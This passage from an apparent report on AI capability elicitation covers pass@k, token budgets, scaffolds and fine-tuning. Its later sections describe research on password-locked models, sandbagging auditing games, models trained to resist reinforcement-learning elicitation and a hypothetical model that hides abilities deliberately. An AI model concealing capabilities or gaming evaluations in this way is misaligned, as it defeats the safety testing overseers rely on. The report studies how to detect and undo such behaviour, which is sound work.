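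The best settings also depend on k. Temperature controls how often the software picks less probable tokens. For one of their smaller models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct one. A team that tunes its settings for pass@1 will understate pass@100 if it reports both from the same runs.

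### When nobody can tell which attempt succeeded

The AI Security Institute (AISI) lists generating several answers and choosing the best as an elicitation technique. Someone or something has to choose, but pass@k leaves that step out. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k describes a user with an oracle that already knows which attempt is right.

The Codex results show how much the benefit of repeated attempts depends on having an oracle to identify a correct one. A version of Codex with extra fine-tuning solved 37.7% of problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the benchmark's tests were used to choose among them, but 44.5% when the choice was the attempt with the highest average token probability. A user without the tests would therefore have gained about 7 percentage points from the extra attempts, rather than about 40.

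Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found a wider gap on mathematics problems between producing a correct answer and selecting it. When they raised the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. They also picked final answers by majority vote or with a second model trained to score answers. Over the same range, the largest improvement from either method was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

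Voting fails whenever a particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

An automatic checker with a small error rate can still accept more wrong answers than correct ones if correct answers are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it will accept about one correct attempt and five wrong ones, so only about one in six of those it accepts will be correct. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises people who rely on automated checking for safety decisions to remeasure the checker's error rates whenever the model generating the answers changes. It also warns against assuming that a majority vote among several judges converges on the truth.

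When answers are easy to check reliably, pass@k comes close to what a user would get. This applies to Model M's task of crashing programs, because anyone can run the input and see whether the program crashes. Brown and colleagues raised one model's score on a set of real software bugs from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time scored 43%. They used the software's own tests to recognise a successful repair. A programmer with a newly reported bug may not have tests that would catch it, and her success rate would then be lower than 56%.

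Pass@k is also the wrong measure for someone who needs every job to succeed. A model with a 90% chance of success per attempt has a pass@10 of almost 100%, but it has only a 35% chance of completing all ten of ten jobs if it gets one attempt at each.

### Longer attempts

McFadyen and colleagues, who work mainly at AISI, tested how much longer runs improve models' scores. They used the same simple scaffold to run six models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The scaffold summarised old material when the conversation grew too long, and let the model submit up to 999 answers in one run. In half the runs, it told the model whether each answer was right. They made five attempts per task in each condition.

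| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
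| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the usual limits were already generous and the experiment raised them by less than a factor of two. The HealthBench score hardly changed even with about 600 times the usual limit. The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others because it is based on twelve tasks and its reported uncertainty is nearly as large as the gain.

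Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting added 25.2 points when the scaffold indicated whether an answer was right and 9.3 points when it did not. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback realistic where a checker already exists, as with code or formal proofs, and less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Even without feedback, they gave credit if any answer in a run was correct. When they counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

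They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newer models did worse on FrontierMath. The scores for the split budget are pass@10, so achieving them in practice requires somebody to recognise the correct attempt. A short attempt at a long task may run out of tokens before making useful progress. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten attempts scored higher than one only when the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens.

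Computer security has given the clearest evidence that common limits are too low. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI in March 2026, reports tests that AISI and the security company Irregular each ran on their own private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, so each further gain required twice as many additional tokens as the one before. Individual runs cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, but evaluations become expensive because they need many tasks and several attempts at each.

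A later AISI article, *More compute, more capability*, explains why a fixed token limit distorts some results more than others. In tests of security and software tasks, the tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time the task would take a skilled person. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions. By the same relationship, a week of human work would take billions. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's exercise The Last Ones simulates an attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

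The computing budget also affects a popular measure of progress, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, which AISI sets at 80%. For the most advanced models, AISI estimated a horizon on security tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher budget. Two evaluators using these budgets could therefore disagree by a factor of seven about the time horizon of current models, and also disagree about how fast models are improving.

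AISI has nevertheless kept the 2.5-million cap for some of its published trends, because without it the newest models succeed on so many of the tasks that the horizon cannot be calculated. The cap keeps models comparable but understates what all of them can do, which is reasonable for a trend line but risky when deciding whether a model needs safeguards.

Evaluators need a rule for when to stop spending. Irregular proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is very small, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI suggests setting the limit where the cost per success is lowest.

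That budget is the most economical, but it may not show the most capability. Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of attempts at $10 each, and on 30% at $20 each. The cost per success is $50 at the smaller budget and about $67 at the larger one, so applying the rule would mean choosing $10 per attempt, where the success rate is a third lower. AISI's other idea is to find the budget beyond which a model stops solving new tasks. This suits a safety decision better, though it means paying for runs above that budget to confirm that the model solves no more tasks.

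### Sixty-eight open problems at $300 each

Mathematics is unusually well suited to testing the effect of computing budgets, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or made popular. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a separate program verifies the result, so it is clear which attempts succeeded.

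Five models each got one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, at costs of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Astra's attempts at all 68 problems cost roughly $20,000 in total, or about $10,000 per problem solved.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the scaffold. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at a cost of more than $220,000.

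| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every attempt, so its success on them in the official run was not luck. Every solution to the other three cost more than $300, so the official limit would have stopped those runs before they finished. On most of the remaining problems, Epoch AI made two to five attempts, all of which failed. These failures are weak evidence about any one problem, because even with a 50% chance of success per attempt, three attempts in a row fail one time in eight.

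Epoch AI gives Astra's score as 3% and does not treat the five solutions as a benchmark result, because the budgets and scaffolds varied. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) explain the reasons for fixing the budget in advance. They cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce AI's mathematical successes but not its failures, which leaves the success rate unknown, and that they often omit the number of attempts and the computing used. Under a fixed budget, every model is tested on the same problems and its failures are included in the score.

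The 3% is still a narrow measurement. Part of the $300 is spent on turning an argument into Lean, which can take more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its written proof was 18 pages long, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also records that by October 29, 2026, 17 of the same 68 problems had solutions from some source, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Budget can't be assumed to explain the whole difference between that total and the 3%, since the models and methods differed too.

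### What the software around the model adds

Extra software does not always help. Adamczewski and Bloom gave their models a scaffold with helper agents, a persistent memory and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In tests on a related set of open conjectures, the helper-agent software and the library had made no difference compared with a basic scaffold. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both in case future models could use them better.

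Software made far more difference to Astra's scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. OpenAI explains how the same kind of gap arose for its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol writes private reasoning before each move, but the official harness deleted it afterwards, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens.

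ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the harness with OpenAI's method of keeping context, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. TNW points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in that harness with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the standard harness at maximum effort.

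More reasoning effort did not always cost more, contrary to the usual assumption. In the standard harness, the run with no reasoning effort cost almost $50,000, nearly twice as much as the best run, and scored only 35.2%. On the games that both harnesses solved, the second harness used 49% fewer tokens. A team that kept the standard harness and only raised its budget would have missed the benefit of changing the harness.

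Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar jump for a different company's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% in the official test to 99.95% with Strands' agent toolkit. Strands is advertising its own product, so the number needs independent confirmation. If it holds up, it would suggest that a good part of the difference between Opus 5 and Astra on this test also came from software.

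A scaffold can also do part of the task. In one advanced harness, Astra could write and run its own code, and it built maze solvers and planning programs for individual games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that the people who set the human baseline had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

### Time limits and human experts

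Comparisons with people also depend on the time allowed. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine-learning research tasks. The agents did better when both had a short time, but the humans gained more from extra hours and did better when both had a long time. Either result alone would give a misleading answer to whether agents had overtaken experts.

In a March 2026 article, AISI says that many earlier models stopped making progress early in long runs because they lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from mistakes. It found that models released from November 2025 onwards could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. AISI also cites a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, where a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress on work that would take a human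 engineer weeks.

These findings weaken the old explanation for the human advantage on long tasks, but none of the studies repeated RE-Bench's comparison by giving people and current agents the same tasks and time limit. Progress has also been uneven. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Equal tokens, equal cost or each model's best

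If scores depend this much on budgets and software, it is unclear what a fair comparison between two models should hold constant. To track progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend using the same protocol and the same wide range of token budgets. Otherwise an apparent improvement in the models may just reflect larger token budgets. But large models use more computing per token than small ones, so two models given the same token budget can use very different amounts of computing.

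Equal cost is closer to the choice a buyer faces, and it can reverse a ranking. Brown and colleagues compared three models of 2024 on software bugs, all in the same scaffold:

| Model | Attempts per bug | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

DeepSeek's model was the weakest of the three on a single attempt, but five attempts with it fixed more bugs than one attempt with either of the others, for less than a third of the price. The comparison again relies on tests to identify a successful fix. Prices reflect a company's commercial strategy as well as the computing involved. When Brown and colleagues measured computing directly, a small Llama model did better than a large one with the same amount of computing on school and competition mathematics, but usually did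 worse on competitive programming.

The sharpest disagreement is about the software. OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings that companies deploy in their products, because those match real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep the comparison fair. Both sides have a point. A company that tunes the software for its own model gains an advantage unrelated to the model's weights. But a neutral harness, like HELM's shared prompt, can hamper one model more than another, and a harness that deletes reasoning most hampers a model trained to rely on it.

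ARC Prize has since decided to report both kinds of result, separately and with clear labels. It says that results from the standard harness show how models compare through the same minimal interface, and that the other results show how well a model does with features its provider designed for it. The second kind is closer to what Harding and Sharadin favour, which is comparing models with each in its own best conditions.

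In the notation used earlier, let E(b) be the set of elicitation methods that fit within a budget b. As b grows, the curves of C(E(b)) for two models may cross. If they do, which model is more capable depends on the budget. This is a good reason to publish scores over a range of budgets, as both AISI and McFadyen and colleagues recommend.

Measured curves are only lower bounds on these ideal curves. McFadyen and colleagues used a single, deliberately simple scaffold. If it suits one model better than another, giving both the same number of tokens will not correct for the difference.

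## When fine-tuning recovers an ability and when it teaches one

Unlike a larger budget or a better scaffold, fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which makes it the strongest elicitation method in common use and also the hardest to interpret. Model M went from crashing 57 programs to crashing 72 after its evaluators trained it on 60 worked solutions. It may already have been able to find the extra flaws, with the training only getting it to do so, or the solutions may have taught it a new technique. We can't tell which from the score alone.

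Evaluators fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they collect examples of the task done well, called demonstrations, and adjust the model's weights to make similar text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task, a grader scores the attempts, and evaluators adjust the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain why the difference matters for safety. Someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability. Teaching a model an ability it lacks takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Before training, the model can get the same score in both cases.

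### How closely the training should resemble the test

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model could pass safety testing by behaving harmfully only when it sees a cue such as the year 2024 in its prompt. She fine-tunes the model on examples of exactly this behaviour, and it succeeds. She has learned very little, because even GPT-2, a weak model that OpenAI released in 2019, could probably learn the behaviour from the same examples. When the training tasks overlap this much with the test tasks, a high score may show only that the skill is easy to teach.

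Evaluators can lower the risk of teaching the skill by training on tasks that differ more from the test, but they are then more likely to miss an ability the model already has. A model may underperform on only a narrow set of tasks, and training on other tasks may not fix that.

To argue that fine-tuning has brought out what a model can do, an evaluator has to show that the training acted on the model's underperformance and then removed it. Training acts on underperformance if a model that performs below its ability on the test tasks also does so on the training tasks.

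If there are enough tasks, dividing them at random will put any kind of failure in both halves or in neither. But dangerous tasks are usually few, so a random split may leave a kind of failure in only one half. If an evaluator splits ten tasks into two groups of five, and the model holds back on just one of the ten, there is an even chance that this task ends up in the test set, so the training won't include it.

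Fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail to remove underperformance for several reasons. If the demonstrations are worse than what the model could do, training on them doesn't penalise underperformance. Human demonstrations may also suit a model badly. On METR's RE-Bench research tasks, AI agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as human experts did, so a model that learned to work like the experts might do worse. A handful of demonstrations may also be too few. And if a model fails on only one training task in a thousand, the failure hardly affects the average error that training reduces.

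Underperformance may also be easy to train away, because a model that holds back may only be following a simple rule, with its skill intact. Refusing is a simple rule too, and training on very few examples is enough to remove it. To test whether underperformance is as easy to remove, researchers have built models with hidden abilities of known size.

### Evidence that an ability was already there

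The number of training examples is one clue to whether fine-tuning recovered an ability or taught it. If a model that programs poorly starts to program well after fine-tuning on a single worked solution, it probably had the skill already, because one solution can hardly teach programming. Harding and Sharadin would also infer this.

Evaluators can also check whether the gain carries over to tasks left out of the training. A gain across unrelated tasks suggests that fine-tuning removed a general habit of holding back, since teaching a model algebra, for example, should mainly improve its algebra.

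The most direct check is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. Suppose a weaker model, run in Model M's scaffold, crashes 20 of the 100 programs before training on the same 60 solutions and 35 after. Model M's gain of 15 programs would then be poor evidence of a hidden skill, because models can evidently learn something new from the solutions.

### The first password-locked models

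A password-locked model performs a task well only if its prompt contains a password, and otherwise performs like a much weaker model. The researchers who build it know how well it performs with the password, so they can measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovers without it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, used this design to test fine-tuning. Like Harding and Sharadin, they do not credit a model with an ability that the prompt itself supplies. They trained most of their locked models on demonstrations from GPT-4 or on reference answers:

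| Task | Locked model | Problems in the dataset | What fine-tuning recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,837 | Most of the hidden performance, often from one demonstration |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | 12,500 | Most of the hidden performance, often from one demonstration |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | 3,726 | A quick gain from few demonstrations, but well short of full performance |
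| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | Mistral-7B | 15,439 | Most of the hidden performance, from a few hundred answers |

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that multiple-choice questions needed more examples because each answer contains little information. A choice among four letters provides at most two bits, while a worked solution shows the model what a whole attempt should look like.

Beyond a few examples, the quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama-7B, outperformed Llama-7B but often stayed far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore see weaker evidence of Claude 3's limits in some of Anthropic's dangerous capability evaluations, which elicited capabilities by training Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

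After fine-tuning on 512 demonstrations from one area of mathematics, the locked model also did as well in the other areas as if the demonstrations had come from all of them. Transfer between subjects in the multiple-choice test was less consistent. Fine-tuning on one domain usually recovered the ability in others, even when each domain had its own password.

The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, with a grader but no demonstrations. In one version, a model wrote 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64. This recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faults. It recovered less in mathematics, because without the password the model behaved like Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were hardly any correct solutions to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) later showed that elicitation by reinforcement learning can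 fail on models that researchers have trained to resist it, although several kinds of monitoring detected these models.

As a control, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from the weak model they were already imitating. Scores still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though those answers were unlikely to have taught the models to outperform the weak model. Some of the locks seem to have been so fragile that almost any training would weaken them slightly. The researchers attribute only a small part of their main results to this effect.

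### Testing the same methods on models with nothing to hide

Researchers can use a locked model to test whether a method recovers an ability, but an evaluator of a real model doesn't know whether it has a hidden ability to recover. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), from AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit FAR.AI, therefore mixed locked and unlocked models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. In their main exercise, one team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities behind a password, and a second team had to identify those two.

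The second team spent up to 160 person-hours on prompting, reading the models' work and examining their internal activity, and classified one model in five correctly. When it was given another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two in five correctly, which is still worse than guessing.

Training was nevertheless very effective at recovering performance. The team took one transcript of Anthropic's Claude Opus solving a task and fine-tuned a model on it repeatedly. A single transcript from the tested task was enough to restore the full performance of both locked models, called Cedar and Oak, although the researchers only tried it on Oak's locked task after the game. The trouble was that other models improved as well:

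| Model | Did it hide an ability on the tested task? | Task demonstrated | Task tested | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | Science questions | Computer security | 17 |
| Cedar | Yes | Science questions | Tic-tac-toe | 41 |
| Oak | Yes | Computer security | Computer security | 35 |
| Oak | Yes | Reasoning puzzles | Computer security | 0 |
| Baobab | No | Science questions | Science questions | 10 |
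| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | Reasoning puzzles | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | Writing code | Reasoning puzzles | 10 |

The number of examples doesn't separate the two groups, since every gain in the table came from a single demonstration. Transfer between tasks doesn't separate them either, because gains carried over both for Cedar, which underperformed broadly, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had no hidden ability. Gains did not carry over for Oak, which underperformed only on the security tasks and is an actual case of the narrow failure that survives training on other tasks. The size of the gain is more informative, but a gain of 10 points could come from either kind of model.

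A single example could teach a model to win at tic-tac-toe in this test, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat the moves in the demonstration. Training on one game raised most models' scores to nearly 100%, whether or not they had hidden anything. Training Cedar on a game of tic-tac-toe hardly changed its scores on the other tasks, as one would expect if it had mainly memorised the moves.

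Oak's 35-point gain is also hard to interpret. Its password restored only 13 points on the same test, so the lock accounts for at most about a third of the gain. The other 22 points may have come from teaching, or from an ability that Oak didn't show with or without the password. Part of the gain may also be luck, because the team chose the stage of training with the largest improvement on the evaluation itself, which inflates the result in the same way as reporting the best of thirty prompts.

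Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing underperformance may be easier than detecting it. They recommend that developers train models on the kind of task being tested, without first establishing whether a model is holding back. This makes sense for a company deciding on safeguards, as long as it accepts that the score may partly reflect skill the model gained from the training.

### Recovering abilities without changing the weights

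In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues compared several elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), they found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the abilities but activation steering failed, and they recommended fine-tuning. Activation steering changes a model's internal values as it runs, without changing its weights.

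Hofstätter and colleagues recovered hidden performance by training models not to refuse harmful requests. When Taylor and colleagues tried this in the auditing games, refusals almost disappeared, but scores on most tasks fell. Taylor and colleagues note that the earlier studies often used training examples much closer to the evaluations, which may explain the difference.

The reference-grafting paper disputes the verdict on activation steering. It reports that a different way of altering a model's internal activity matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. The method also brought out hidden programming ability in three coding models. An adjustment derived from one dataset recovered hidden performance on another without loss.

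When a method improves performance without changing the model's weights, the gain is harder to attribute to teaching. What the method inserts into the model's activity could still contain part of the answer. The transfer between datasets makes this less likely, because an adjustment that contained answers to one set of questions should help little on another.

### Whether an artificially hidden ability resembles a natural one

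All of these experiments used models deliberately made to underperform. Researchers usually added the lock by fine-tuning a finished model, and earlier work had found that such changes tend to be superficial and easy to undo.

Greenblatt and colleagues tested this concern on very small models, with 18 million weights, that applied sequences of simple functions to a row of numbers. Some models had the lock from the start of training and others received it afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to reach the same level of recovery. The number of demonstrations was still small, but this was a toy task, and nobody knows whether the factor would be similar for a large language model.

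A natural ability may also be less prominent inside the model than the ones Greenblatt and colleagues studied. For most tasks, they trained a separate copy of the base model to do well, then trained the locked model to imitate that copy when given the password. The locked model had therefore already practiced doing the task well. A skill that a model picked up from scattered texts and never practiced might take far more examples to bring out. For this reason, the researchers consider their results less informative about ordinary under-elicitation than about deliberate concealment.

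Taylor and colleagues point out that their models concealed abilities out of a fixed habit, while a future model that does so deliberately might reason about each case and adapt when evaluators try to get around it. That could make the hidden ability harder to elicit, or the concealment easier to catch if the reasoning is visible. Both locked models in their main exercise were based on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and with ten models across two games they could not estimate how often the methods work.

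The reference-grafting paper provides some evidence that the origin of the underperformance matters less than one might fear. Its method also worked on models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, which the paper describes as more natural than using a password. Recovery rates for these models were 95 to 101% in three model families. But researchers had set up the rewards that produced the behaviour.

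Experiments of this kind cannot rule out an ability that nobody knows how to elicit. Researchers have to measure the hidden performance to know how much of it a method recovered, so they can only test methods on abilities they can already elicit some other way.

### Measuring how much information the training supplied

Donoway and colleagues propose a more precise measure than the number of examples. They start from a model's prediction error, expressed in bits. If a model gives the correct answer probability p, its error is −log₂ p. A model that guesses at random among four options has an error of 2 bits, and one that is certain of the right answer has an error of 0.

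Their measure, called excess description length, is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the model's error on training example i just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average error on new examples. It adds up how much worse the model was during training than at the end. Donoway and colleagues interpret the total as the useful information that the model absorbed from the training data.

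Two models can have the same scores before and after training but need different amounts of information from the examples. In an invented case, both start by guessing on four-option questions, train on 100 examples, and finish with an average error of 0.2 bits. The first has an error of 2 bits on each of the first five examples and 0.2 bits on each of the other 95, for a total of 29 bits. Subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves 9 bits. The second improves steadily, so its error averages 1.1 bits, and the same calculation gives 90 bits, ten times as much.

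A low figure is consistent with a latent ability but doesn't prove there is one. Donoway and colleagues point out that a single example can reveal much of an underlying rule, so a model may learn a simple new rule from little data. The short demonstration game of tic-tac-toe, for example, taught a winning sequence. Models also absorb some information just by learning the required answer format, which improves early results without improving the skill. The measure depends on the training method as well, so comparisons between models need the same settings. The measure is probably most useful alongside a control model, which gives some idea of how much it takes to teach the task.

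### Whether reinforcement learning elicits or teaches

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which companies use to make models better at mathematics and programming. A program checks each of the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Many researchers assumed that models discover new ways of reasoning through this training, as game-playing programs discover new strategies.

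Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the assumption by comparing models before and after such training. They used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, with values of k up to 1,024. If the training teaches new skills, the trained model should solve problems the original fails to solve even in hundreds of attempts.

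The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each got 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts declined. Results on programming and on mathematics with images were similar.

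With so many attempts, an original model might reach some correct answers by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. On one set of school mathematics problems, the original model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model did so for 23. Lucky guesses are much less likely in programming, where a solution has to pass many tests.

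Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but with somewhat less variety. They contrast it with distillation, which is supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning. A distilled model with 7 billion weights beat the original at every number of attempts, so it does seem to have learned something from distillation.

This reverses a common view, in which demonstrations bring out existing skills and rewards create new ones. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the type of training doesn't settle the matter. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the original model. In the ideal case, the trained model's probability for each answer is then proportional to

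(original probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose correct answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. An original probability of 0.1% becomes about 96%, which looks like a new ability although the model already had it in a weak form. If the original probability is one in a billion, the result is still only about 0.002%.

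Li and Liu call training elicitation if it makes a model more likely to do things it could already produce within a practical budget, and creation if it lets the model do things it previously couldn't within that budget. The distinction therefore depends on the budget. A solution that the model produces in 0.1% of attempts is unlikely to appear in ten attempts but almost certain to appear in 10,000. Training that makes this solution common could count as creation under the smaller budget and elicitation under the larger one.

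In practice, the limit may be tighter than the formula implies, because training can only reward solutions that the model produces. Yue and colleagues used eight attempts per problem in some of their training runs. If a model's success rate on a problem is 0.1%, all eight attempts fail more than 99% of the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the reason that standard training stalls on the hardest problems, and argues that choosing and ordering the training problems in a curriculum can take a model past its original limits.

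Other replies argue that training can combine skills in new ways. According to *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), reinforcement learning improves the separate steps a model can already do, until it can complete long chains of reasoning that were absent from the original model. A simple calculation makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.0006% of the time, and even 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem on its first attempt 35% of the time. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore let a model do something that was practically impossible before.

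The two sides may therefore agree on much of what happens inside the model and disagree about whether to call the result new. Their data also conflict, since *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* cites studies in which pass@k rose substantially after training, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues observed.

The choice of problems and models may account for some of the conflict. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) cites evidence that the training works best on problems a model can solve, but not reliably. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that the method has worked less well on Meta's Llama models than on Alibaba's Qwen models, so the earlier training matters too. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites work supporting the claim that models learn to combine skills they already have,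 but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

The evidence from Yue and colleagues is strong for the models they tested, which were fairly small and came from openly available training runs. They suggested that much longer training, or interaction with an environment over many turns, might get past the limit they found. Leading companies have reason to try both, so it would be risky to assume that what the original model can do in many attempts is a ceiling on what further training could produce. To find out what a particular training run did, an evaluator can give the model the same large number of attempts before and after the run and look for problems that only the trained model solves.

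## Which failures count against the model

A software agent may fail a task because its scaffold cut off half of the instructions, or because the model can't follow the mathematics. An evaluator who counts both failures against the model will understate what it can do, and one who excuses too many failures will overstate it.

In March 2024, METR published *Guidelines for capability elicitation*, which gives a procedure for deciding which failures count against the model. METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet run a full evaluation using the procedure, or tested by experiment whether the kinds of failure it distinguished behave differently.

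### From basic elicitation to the test set

The procedure starts with basic elicitation. Evaluators fine-tune the model at least enough that it follows instructions, uses its tools and keeps working towards a goal. The scaffold must let it reason step by step, run commands and see the results, and handle tasks too long for it to take in at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluators use whichever performs best.

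They then run the agent on the development set, identify the most important causes of failure, try to remove them, and repeat. They can stop once they have dealt with every easily fixed failure and all the major types of failure. They can also stop after removing the five most important causes, if that only exposes new ones. METR's *Resources* estimates that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month.

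Only then do the evaluators run the test set, where they may correct some failures but not others. METR divides failures into three kinds:

| Kind | What defines it | Two examples | What evaluators do on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists that works for nearly any task | The agent software cuts off the instructions; the model refuses on ethical grounds | Correct it |
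| Real | There is no obvious fix | The model misunderstands a difficult technical concept; it struggles to use information from earlier in the task | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this task but might do harm on others | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens; the browsing tool misreads certain websites | Correct it, or try to fix it on the development set and count what remains |

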